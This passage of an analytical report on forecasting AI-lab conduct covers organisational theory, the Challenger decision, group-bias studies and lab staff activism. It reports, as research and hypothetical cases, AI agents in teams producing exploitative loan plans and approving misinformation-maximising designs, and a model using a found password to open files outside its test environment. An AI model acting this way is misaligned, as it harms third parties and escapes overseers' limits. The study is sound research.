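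The wrong remedy can make things worse. If a regulator offers friendly advice to a calculating lab, the lab will accept it and keep the money it saves by not complying. If a regulator heavily fines a lab that has a reasonable objection, its managers may stop volunteering information. Fines can motivate a disorganised lab to improve, but they don't clarify which team should have sent a missing report.

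Kagan and Scholz thought that each picture fitted some companies and that regulators should be ready to switch between them. The missed deadline looks the same from outside in each case, so it can be hard to know which picture applies. A forecaster can check whether the lab also breaks rules that would have taken very little money or effort to obey. If it does, calculation is an unlikely explanation. If it had also criticised those rules in public beforehand, disagreement is more likely than incompetence.

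A single lab can also fit all three pictures at once. Its finance team might be counting the savings while its researchers object to publication and nobody has scheduled the deadline.

### Adopting a rule without changing the work

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why complying on paper can be a stable arrangement. Organisations need the approval of governments, funders and the public, so they adopt the offices, plans and policies that people expect a responsible organisation to have. When these don't suit the daily work, managers can avoid the conflict by decoupling, which means adopting a rule formally while the work goes on as before. They then rely on trust and avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap.

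For example, a lab's policy team may sincerely write that the lab will pause training if a model reaches a certain level of danger, but the training team may never have built a way to measure that level during a run. Each team may assume the other has dealt with it.

Meyer and Rowan offered a theory of decoupling but didn't measure how common it is. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (James Westphal and Edward Zajac, 2001) later documented clear cases in which American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares and then didn't carry them out. This happened more often where top executives had more power over the board. So the people view and the procedures view can both be partly right. A procedure lets the organisation promise one thing and do another, but whether it does so depends partly on who can stop the executives.

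The gap between written rules and practice can also close. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett 2010) describes an American elementary school where a new principal began enforcing accountability rules that teachers were used to treating loosely. The teachers were distressed and resisted. A forecaster who expects a lab to disregard its written commitments may be wrong if the lab appoints someone who takes them literally.

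### Companies that help define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies help to create the meaning of the laws that govern them, whereas forecasters usually assume that this meaning is fixed. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, banned discrimination in employment but did not define it. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to study how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and rules. These showed that employers were paying attention to the law but left managers a good deal of freedom.

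These structures then influenced the courts. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) described how personnel managers promoted internal grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had clearly accepted that they gave any. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. In a later study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and other colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures, often without examining whether they worked.

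The same thing could happen to a law that requires "adequate" biological testing. A regulator with few experts may ask the labs what adequate testing involves. The labs describe what they already do, consultants turn the description into a standard, and a court later accepts it. A forecaster who predicted that the labs would comply would be right even if no lab had changed its tests.

Some such structures do change outcomes, however. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces and found that diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, while making specific staff or committees responsible for the result was more effective. That is a reason to find out whether a lab's published safety policy makes a named person responsible for the outcome.

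### The Challenger launch

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had largely followed the rules when they decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it failed in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called NASA's decision-making flawed. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, and Vaughan had also expected to find misconduct when she began her research.

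On her account, the decision began years earlier. Engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would not damage the O-rings, but they found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that the rings had a safety margin and a backup, and declared the risk acceptable. The shuttle flew safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When later flights came back with worse damage, they repeated the process and accepted a little more each time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to see as normal what they would once have treated as a warning.

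In January 1985 a shuttle took off after several very cold days with its booster joints at about 53°F, and hot gas got past some of the primary O-rings that sealed them. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, suspected the cold was the cause. That July he warned his managers in a memo that a joint failure could kill people. Thiokol set up a team to work on the joints, but the flights continued.

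On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a forecast overnight low of about 18°F, 34 people at Thiokol and two NASA centres discussed the launch by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F. NASA managers attacked the reasoning because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F and nobody had proposed such a limit before. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

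Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then said the managers had to decide, and told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers agreed to launch, and Thiokol returned to the call with a new recommendation. When NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. The people in Florida and Alabama couldn't see the group in Utah, and many did not realise the Thiokol engineers still objected.

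Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials on the call treated the matter as settled at their level and didn't report the dispute to the senior officials who made the final launch decision. Nobody intended harm. The engineers raised the danger in the proper meeting, the managers demanded data as they usually did, and the paperwork was in order.

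Boisjoly and McDonald disputed that the meeting was ordinary. They said that the contractor had to show at earlier reviews that the shuttle was ready to fly, but this time NASA wanted proof that it would fail. Vaughan replied that NASA managers always challenged contractors harshly and that Thiokol's data were inconsistent. If Boisjoly and McDonald were right, pressure to launch changed how people used the routine, and the case is better evidence for the incentives view than Vaughan allowed. Thiokol was also negotiating a new contract with NASA at the time.

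The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan used culture to explain what she should have explained by power. The engineers had not come to see the cold as normal by the evening before the Challenger launch; their superiors overruled them. This is a good objection to treating the final decision as normalisation, but a weaker one to her account of the previous five years, when the engineers themselves kept accepting the O-ring erosion.

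The records of earlier flights also contained evidence that nobody used. The four earlier flights with the coldest joints all had O-ring damage, compared with three of the roughly 20 warmer ones. But the engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damage, which hid the pattern. That failure looks more like Kagan and Scholz's incompetent organisation than like recklessness.

Normalisation is also much easier to recognise after an accident. NASA had accepted many other known risks that never destroyed a shuttle, so an observer in 1985 could not have predicted this disaster just by noticing that engineers were getting used to an anomaly. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after foam struck its wing, and investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes in a similar way. Their finding supports Vaughan's account, but it is not fully independent evidence because the investigators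 drew on her work.

Hardy's remark matters for the people view because, if NASA would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation, Lund could probably have stopped the launch that night by refusing to change his mind. The procedure gave the choice to four managers, but it didn't force them to choose as they did.

### A hypothetical reporting duty

In a hypothetical example, a new law requires frontier labs to report any "serious safety incident" to a regulator within 15 days of discovering it. Everyone at one lab, from the chief executive down, supports the law.

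Before the law passed, the policy team persuaded legislators to add the word "serious" so that trivial reports wouldn't overwhelm the regulator. The legal team now has to define it. It tells colleagues to report anything that harmed, or nearly harmed, someone outside the company, because they are busy and need a clear test. This test is already narrower than the law, which doesn't mention outsiders.

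On day 1, a researcher finds that an unreleased model used a password it had come across to open a file outside its test environment. Testing is meant to find odd behaviour, and something similar happened last month. The researcher records it as a test result, changes the password and carries on.

On day 5, the security team reviews the record. Its incident form covers intruders, stolen data and affected customers. There were none, so the team closes the case, which is correct under its own rules.

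On day 9, a second researcher reads the closed case and takes it to a lawyer. The lawyer asks everyone to stop writing about it until she has established the facts, because careless messages could later mislead a court. Her request is sensible, but it prevents colleagues on another project from learning that their model has done the same thing.

On day 13, the draft report reaches the policy team, which had told legislators that such events were rare. The team worries that the report will sound alarming and asks for more context. On day 15, the lab sends two paragraphs about "an access anomaly, since resolved", and the regulator files them.

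The report depended on four judgements, by the researcher, the security team, the lawyer and the policy team. Even if each had a 90 per cent chance of passing on what mattered, the chance that all four would is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A forecaster could not have learned this from a survey showing that everyone supported the law, and would have learned more by asking for a blank copy of the security team's incident form.

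If there were a second route to the regulator, independent of the first and equally reliable, the chance that the regulator learns what mattered would rise to about 88 per cent. But if people on both routes follow the same legal guidance, they will tend to miss the same incidents. Larger fines might make the lawyer more careful, or might lead her to define "serious" even more narrowly.

The lab also sent a report only because the second researcher reopened a case that her colleagues had correctly closed. The procedures explain why the report depended on reopening the case, but not why she reopened it.

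## Do individual dispositions survive group decision-making?

If the people view is right, a meeting of cautious people should usually make more cautious decisions than a meeting of reckless people. On the strictest versions of the incentives and procedures views, the choice of attendees shouldn't matter, because competition or routine determines the outcome.

In *Research Bets and Behavioral IR* (2017), the political scientist Robert Powell doubted that research on individuals could tell us much about how groups act. He pointed out that the actors in most theories of international politics are aggregates, such as states, ministries, political parties and rebel factions. He saw two ways to bring psychology into these theories, and serious problems with both. The first is to assume that states share any tendency psychologists find in individuals, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss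 than to make a gain. But evidence about individuals only weakly supports an assumption about states. The second is to make individuals the main actors, but then the theorist has to work out how their choices combine into one decision. Powell thought the field had long faced that problem and mostly not overcome it.

A forecaster who writes that a lab "is afraid of losing its lead" makes the first of these moves. Research on frightened people is relevant to the lab only if fear affects a committee's decisions in roughly the way it affects a person's. Powell's objection means that somebody has to check whether this is true, but it doesn't show that dispositions disappear in groups.

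### Groups can keep their members' biases

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested whether groups show three biases that earlier studies had found in individuals and that may make conflict more likely. They ran three experiments with nearly 4,000 participants, some deciding alone, some in groups of equals and some in groups with a leader.

Reactive devaluation is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In 2002 the psychologist Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported that Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace proposal lower if they believed Palestinians had written it.

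The intentionality bias is a readiness to see harm as deliberate. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable project, knowing it will affect the environment and not caring how. When the project harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped intentionally.

The last is risk-seeking when facing losses. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result, but only 22 per cent chose it when it was described as leaving 400 dead.

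Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Neither having a leader nor deciding as equals significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups did about as well as groups of similar people, but were slightly more prone to disagreement. So for these biases at least, treating a committee like a person may be a reasonable approximation. But the researchers formed the groups from strangers. Colleagues who have argued for years might correct each other better than strangers do, or they might have stopped trying to.

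It may seem odd that discussion didn't help. In *Bias in Judgment* (1996), Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer explained why there is no general answer to whether groups are more or less biased than their members. Suppose 70 per cent of people would make a certain mistake alone, and we put them into groups of three. If each group follows its majority, the share of groups that make the mistake is

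3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784,

so the groups do worse than individuals. But if one person who sees the right answer can always convince the other two, a group goes wrong only when all three members do. That happens 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, of the time.

One person can most easily convince a group when the right answer is easy to demonstrate. In the "Linda problem", people read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) found that 58 per cent of individuals wrongly chose the second, compared with 48 per cent of pairs and 26 per cent of groups of three. If everyone who saw the answer had persuaded their partners, only about 34 per cent of pairs and 20 per cent of groups of three would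 have got it wrong, so people who saw the answer didn't always persuade the others, even though the proof is simple.

Nobody can prove how far a government should discount a rival's offer in the way they can prove that a sum is wrong. A lab's safety team might therefore catch a colleague's arithmetic error in a test report but fail to notice that its members all dislike a rule mainly because a hostile politician wrote it.

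### Four decades of presidential meetings

Experiments with strangers can't show whether dispositions matter when a president takes part in the decision. Jost and colleagues used American archives to compare three models of how groups reach decisions about adversaries. In the emergence model, the members' dispositions have no systematic link to the group's decision. In the leader model, the decision follows the leader's disposition, and in the adviser model, it follows the advisers' dispositions.

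The study uses records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988, from Truman's presidency to Reagan's. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council and the rest were informal. The records contain 104,504 speech acts, each an uninterrupted stretch of one person's words, from 1,134 identified speakers.

Jost and colleagues then estimated how hawkish each speaker was, meaning how ready to support the use of force. Judging this from what people argued in the meetings would have been circular, so they used Cold War surveys of other members of the American foreign policy elite, who had answered 15 questions on matters such as using force to contain communism. They used a machine-learning model to estimate how the answers varied with traits such as party, education, decade of birth, and military or diplomatic experience, and then to give each speaker a score between 0 and 1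 based on the speaker's biography. They also adjusted for Democrats having been more hawkish than Republicans in the early Cold War.

To measure the advisers' influence, they gave more weight to those who spoke more and left the president out. They illustrate the method with an excerpt from a meeting under Eisenhower in which Admiral Arthur Radford (0.721) speaks twice, and Vice President Richard Nixon (0.416) and the treasury secretary, George Humphrey (0.535), speak once each. The simple average for the three advisers is 0.557, but the weighted average is

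(2 × 0.721 + 0.416 + 0.535)/4 ≈ 0.598.

The same people would count as a more dovish group if Nixon did most of the talking.

The records show that presidents and their advisers deliberated in these meetings. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' speech acts asked for information, ideas or recommendations, and participants debated something in 64 per cent of the meetings. Hawks talked more about threats and violence, and doves more about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view. On average, advisers recommended what their biographies would suggest. Those at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th, though a hawk who argues for restraint may be especially persuasive.

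The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries. Of these, 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. The table shows how many conflictual decisions Jost and colleagues would expect in a meeting when each measure is at its lowest and at its highest, with other factors held at their averages.

| Whose hawkishness | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
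| Everyone who spoke, simple average | 0.093 | 0.608 |
| The president | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Advisers, weighted by how often they spoke | 0.136 | 0.420 |

Moving from the most dovish set of advisers to the most hawkish therefore triples the expected number of conflictual decisions, but few real staff changes are that large. In the equation, the logarithm of the expected number rises by 2.983 for each point of adviser hawkishness, so an increase of 0.1 point multiplies the expected number by e^0.298, or about 1.35.

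These results are evidence against the emergence model, and so against the strictest forms of the incentives and procedures views. The groups' composition predicted their decisions even after controlling for the agenda, the number of people from each department, American power and recent challenges from other states. But the emergence model is easy to refute, because any systematic relationship between a group's composition and its decisions would contradict it. Someone who thinks rivalry or routine usually dominates can still accept that advisers make some difference.

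A forecaster also can't predict much about a single meeting from these figures. If conflictual decisions occur at random around the expected number, as the equation assumes, a meeting with the most dovish advisers has a 1 − e^−0.136, or 13 per cent, chance of producing at least one. With the most hawkish advisers the chance is 34 per cent, so most of their meetings would still produce none. Adviser hawkishness is more useful for predicting a government's behaviour over a few hundred meetings.

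The weak result for presidents deserves less confidence than the result for advisers, because the data cover only eight presidents. The estimate for presidential hawkishness is also imprecise. Going by its standard error, the most hawkish president could plausibly have made anything from about 20 per cent fewer to 40 per cent more conflictual decisions than the most dovish. The biographical measure rates Eisenhower as fairly dovish, yet his administration made 329 of the 702 conflictual decisions. Jost and colleagues found no support for the leader model when they excluded him, but that test had only seven presidents.

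### Do presidents choose advisers who agree with them?

A president who has already decided to be tough may appoint hawkish advisers, just as a company's board may hire a manager whose style it already wants. The advisers' dispositions would then predict policy without causing it.

Jost and colleagues tested in several ways whether presidents chose people like themselves. If they did, hawkishness should vary mostly between administrations. Only about 4 to 18 per cent of the variation lay between administrations, and the rest was among people serving the same president. The people whom presidents appointed to senior national security posts were also not systematically closer to them in hawkishness than the others they had considered.

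The results also held in comparisons of meetings within the same administration, which remove the effect of anything about a president that stays the same. Because presidents may have invited hawks to particular meetings, the study also set aside the meeting data and measured the average hawkishness of the council's most senior members each month. The United States entered more military disputes in months when that average was higher.

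These checks make selection a less convincing explanation, but they can't rule it out. A president who becomes readier to use force halfway through a term may replace a dove with a hawk, and comparing meetings within one administration wouldn't account for that change. The measure could also reflect something other than hawkishness that people with similar careers share.

In early 1968 Lyndon Johnson replaced his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, who had come to doubt the Vietnam War, with Clark Clifford, who had supported it. Within weeks Clifford was pressing Johnson to stop escalating. Johnson chose Clifford himself but didn't get the advice he expected, and a forecaster who relied on Clifford's record would have been wrong too.

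The answer probably also depends on how a government works. Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, reviews research on officials and relates their influence to how centralised decisions are and what leaders look for in choosing them. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, add that leaders design decision-making processes partly to control advisers' influence. For example, an AI lab's chief executive who depends on the head of safety for information can still decide whether to hear from her before or after setting the launch date.

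### What an inexperienced leader misses

The same advisers can also have different effects under different leaders. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) compares the American decisions to fight Iraq in 1991 and 2003, which involved many of the same officials. Dick Cheney was defense secretary in 1991 and vice president in 2003, while Colin Powell went from chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to secretary of state. But the presidents had very different foreign policy experience. George H. W. Bush had run the CIA and been ambassador to the United Nations, while his son George W. Bush had been governor of Texas.

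Saunders argues that a strong team can't make up for a leader who doesn't know the subject. George W. Bush's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse, she argues, while his father's experience kept many of the same people in check. An experienced leader knows what to ask and notices what is missing from a briefing. Advisers who expect this have a reason to prepare more carefully, even without open checks on their work, which might damage trust. Experience also affects how leaders delegate, and so what information their advisers gather. It affects whether leaders can get varied advice and how much they favour options that merely look certain.

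But the two wars differed in more than the presidents' experience. The 1991 war was fought to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, while the 2003 war was fought to overthrow the Iraqi government, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jost and colleagues tested the idea on their Cold War records and found that hawkish advisers had no less effect under experienced presidents than under inexperienced ones. That doesn't refute Saunders, who was mainly explaining how well leaders judge and reduce the risks of what they choose. An experienced president and a novice might both follow hawkish advice, but the experienced one might insist on a better plan for the occupation.

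Experience in one field also transfers poorly to another. Chess masters lose much of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are in random places. A lab executive who spent 20 years in consumer software might run meetings well but be unable to tell whether the biological testing team has left something out.

### Groups compete harder than individuals

Groups differ more clearly from their members when deciding whether to cooperate with someone else. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), the psychologist Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in situations where each side can gain by exploiting the other. Many used versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which resembles the choice two labs face between slowing down and racing. Groups dealing with groups were generally more competitive than individuals dealing with individuals.

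Wildschut and colleagues traced the difference to fear and greed. People expect another group to be more aggressive than another person, so they want to protect themselves. Group members can also support each other in taking more and tell themselves they are being loyal. Someone who would be ashamed to cheat a stranger may find it easier after two colleagues have called it sensible.

The gap was larger when the two sides' interests conflicted sharply, when the members had to make a joint decision, and when the two sides could talk freely. Rival AI labs seem to fit all three conditions, though competition law limits what they may discuss. The gap was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate, cooperating after cooperation and competing after competition. If that result holds outside the experiments, groups may cooperate more once they learn that exploiting the other side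 doesn't benefit them.

Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed experiments in which groups came closer than individuals to the choices that standard economic theory predicts for selfish players. In the trust game, a sender receives some money and can pass any amount to a responder. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the responder can return any amount to the sender. A selfish responder returns nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing. Groups send less than individuals do. They have also made smaller offers than individuals in games where they divide money with another party.

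"Better" in the title means better for the group's own interests. But two selfish groups may both end up poorer than two individuals who trusted each other.

One exception is a 1997 experiment by the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui, in which people divided money with others who had no say. Pairs tended to move towards the more generous member's choice. It can be embarrassing to argue for greed after a colleague has argued for kindness, so a group might become more or less selfish depending on which argument its members would be ashamed to make. In a lab where "we have a duty to stay ahead" sounds noble, someone who wants to race has less reason to be embarrassed about arguing for it.

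### Discussion can push a group further

Groups can end up more extreme than their members. In 1961 James Stoner, then a student at MIT, found that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had on average before discussion. Later researchers found that groups became more cautious on some questions. Discussion generally moves people further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation.

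One explanation is that a group leaning one way mostly produces arguments for that side, so its members hear reasons they hadn't thought of. Another is that people want to be at least as committed as their colleagues, so some take a more extreme position when they learn how strongly the others feel.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, 2007) describes small groups in two Colorado cities that discussed questions including whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. After talking, people in liberal Boulder supported the treaty more strongly, while people in conservative Colorado Springs supported it less. Members of each group also agreed with each other more than before.

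A forecaster who averages the members' opinions will therefore sometimes place a group too close to the middle. If executives at one lab rate their support for a safety rule at 4 out of 10 on average, and those at another rate theirs at 6, the labs might seem only slightly different in a survey but adopt opposite positions after each holds a long meeting.

The groups that Kertzer and colleagues studied were about as biased as individuals, so discussion doesn't always make judgements more extreme. This polarisation is weaker when members start out evenly divided or have already heard each other's arguments, as people who have worked together for years probably have.

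### Why biases can survive when cooperation doesn't

Groups behaved much like individuals in the studies of bias and quite differently in the studies of competition. The two kinds of study measure different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

A bias such as reactive devaluation is a difference in behaviour between two conditions. Suppose people deciding alone accept a proposal 70 per cent of the time if it came from an ally and 50 per cent if it came from an adversary, and the same people deciding in groups accept it 50 and 30 per cent of the time. The groups are as biased as the individuals, since the gap is 20 points in both cases, but they are much less cooperative whoever made the offer.

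The causes probably differ too. Someone who distrusts an adversary brings that distrust to the meeting, and their colleagues may share it or be unable to prove it wrong. But some of a group's competitiveness arises only once the group forms, because until then no member has teammates to be loyal to or a rival team to fear.

Jost and colleagues also measured a difference between groups, in their case more and less hawkish sets of advisers. Their finding would hold even if every group in the archive was more aggressive than its members would have been alone. Overall, the evidence suggests that members' dispositions are more useful for comparing organisations than for predicting how any one of them will behave. If the people who settle Lab A's policy are more cautious than those who settle Lab B's, a forecaster can reasonably expect Lab A to be more willing to slow down. But both labs may be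 less willing to slow down than their executives would be if each executive could make a private deal with one trusted counterpart.

Even the ranking may not survive group decision-making. The discursive dilemma shows that the order of votes can reverse a decision without anyone changing their mind. None of these studies covered AI companies, so applying their findings to labs requires some guesswork.

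### Organisations made of identical AI agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in roles set by written instructions. All the agents were copies of the same model, so the researchers could compare a team with a single agent without worrying that the team had attracted a different kind of member.

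The researchers used 12 scenarios in which commercial success conflicted with ethical behavior. In ten, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, an AI software team built either a system that recommends news articles or one that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers measured results directly, such as how many sepsis cases the system missed.

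Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better commercially and worse ethically than single agents. In one scenario, agents were asked for ways to make a bank's consumer loans more profitable. Shen and colleagues based it on the conduct of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million after steering minority borrowers into more expensive loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers and proposed a financial health programme instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically. Teams scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

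Single agents refused to write proposals more often than teams did, which raised the single agents' ethics scores, but refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the difference in scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and an agent that was only producing financial projections often didn't consider what they were for. Agents that did raise ethical concerns had little effect, because other agents ignored their emails and then stopped including them. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and didn't point out the conflict.

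These failures resemble the imagined incident report that four teams weakened in turn, and they seem to support the procedures view, but the study's other results are more mixed. Across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some flat and some with a clear hierarchy, structure made little difference. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more, which is closer to what the people view predicts. However, all of these organisations divided up the work, so the comparison couldn't show what would happen if every agent had to consider the whole problem.

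The teams' ethical disadvantage depended heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved, but the gap of 0.142 between them didn't shrink. The gap was largely absent in two OpenAI models, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

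Shen and colleagues compare their teams' problems with those of human organisations, but this is only an analogy. The agents had no salaries, reputations or careers to protect, and an ignored agent couldn't resign or call a journalist. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots, whereas a lab can hire people with different ones. Above all, the gap nearly vanished on some tasks when the researchers switched to a later model from the same company. An effect that varies so much between models can't be a general law of organisations, and nobody can tell from these experiments which model a human workforce most resembles.

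## Staff opinion and company conduct at the AI labs, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, employees of AI labs have signed letters, resigned and talked to reporters often enough that we can compare what they wanted with what their employers did. But most of what outsiders know about staff opinion comes from the people who chose to speak.

### What a count of signatures shows

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI could soon accelerate its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the count soon passed 1,200. He also quoted a tally from the evening of 28 July that compared the number of signatures from each company with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

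| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff disagreed with the statement. If the signatories meant what they signed, at least 3.3 per cent agreed with it, and the true figure could be anything from there up to nearly everyone. Let N be the number of employees, S the number who signed, and q the chance that an employee who agrees will actually sign. If nobody signs without agreeing, then

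share who agree = S/(q × N).

OpenAI's total later reached 394 signatures, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. That is 3.8 per cent of the same headcount. The signatures don't show what share of the staff agreed. It would be about 7.5 per cent if half of those who agreed signed, but about 75 per cent if only one in 20 did.

Comparing labs is risky for the same reason. The share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, which probably made his staff more comfortable signing. If Anthropic staff who agreed were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI staff who agreed, the two workforces could have held the same views.

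The headcounts also include salespeople and accountants. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers and all 394 signatories were among them, then at least 19 per cent of its researchers agreed. That share matters more for a forecast about testing than the figure for the whole company. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known names had signed.

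Those names included Amodei and other lab leaders, such as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. The statement is therefore a poor test of whether staff can change their employers' positions, because many of the employers already agreed with them on this question.

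The request was also milder than much of the coverage suggested. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. They did not ask their employers to slow down at once. But in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Someone who relied on that headline would have misunderstood what staff wanted.

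Even people who signed the same one-sentence statement disagreed about what should follow. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

### Why most employees say nothing

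An employee who doesn't sign may be afraid or may not care, and the two lead to different forecasts. Frightened employees might speak up once it seems safe, while indifferent ones probably won't, so a lab could face a sudden revolt after years of quiet if fear was what kept its staff from signing.

There is some evidence that fear kept lab staff quiet. Connor Leahy, who works for a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that they had long avoided speaking publicly because they were scared of seeming alarmist. The report, which The Irish Times republished, describes what happened in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. This may not represent wider staff opinion, because people choose which group chats to join and the reporters spoke to only a dozen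 employees across several companies.

The OpenAI employee who replied to Kovařík gave the more mundane explanation that most people anywhere treat their job as a job and have no strong beliefs about where the work is heading. The employee added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, so newcomers brought the habits of their old employers. If that is right, a forecaster shouldn't assume that the researchers who built the company's reputation for worrying about AI are still typical of its staff.

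Resignations show more about the person who resigns than about the colleagues who stay. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but few people would give up so much to speak, and those who do may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

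Comparing letters over time doesn't solve the problem either. About 120 current and former employees publicly backed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and nearly ten times as many signed the pacing statement two years later. Staff may have become more worried, but the labs had also grown, the later request was easier to accept, and this time the bosses had signed too.

### Two protests that worked

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's part in Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and it published a ban on developing AI for weapons. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the protest contributed to the decision not to renew.

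The employees got most of what they had asked for, but the contract was small by Google's standards, so the company could end an embarrassing argument at little expense. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the military still got its analysis. In February 2025 Google dropped its prohibition on AI for weapons and surveillance, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Someone who predicted in 2018 that the staff would win would have been right about the contract but wrong about how long the policy would last.

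OpenAI's staff won a more dramatic victory in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, reportedly because members believed he had misled them. Transformer reports that 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had offered to hire anyone who left, so the signatories could credibly threaten to leave together. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

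The revolt shows that staff can overrule a board, but it is weaker evidence of what they thought about Altman. Some may have signed because they were angry at how the board had acted, because they were worried about a planned sale of employee shares, or because nearly everyone else had signed. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on the safety of future, far more capable AI, called on the board to resign but apparently did not sign the letter. Kokotajlo and at least two others known for their concerns about safety also do not seem to have signed.

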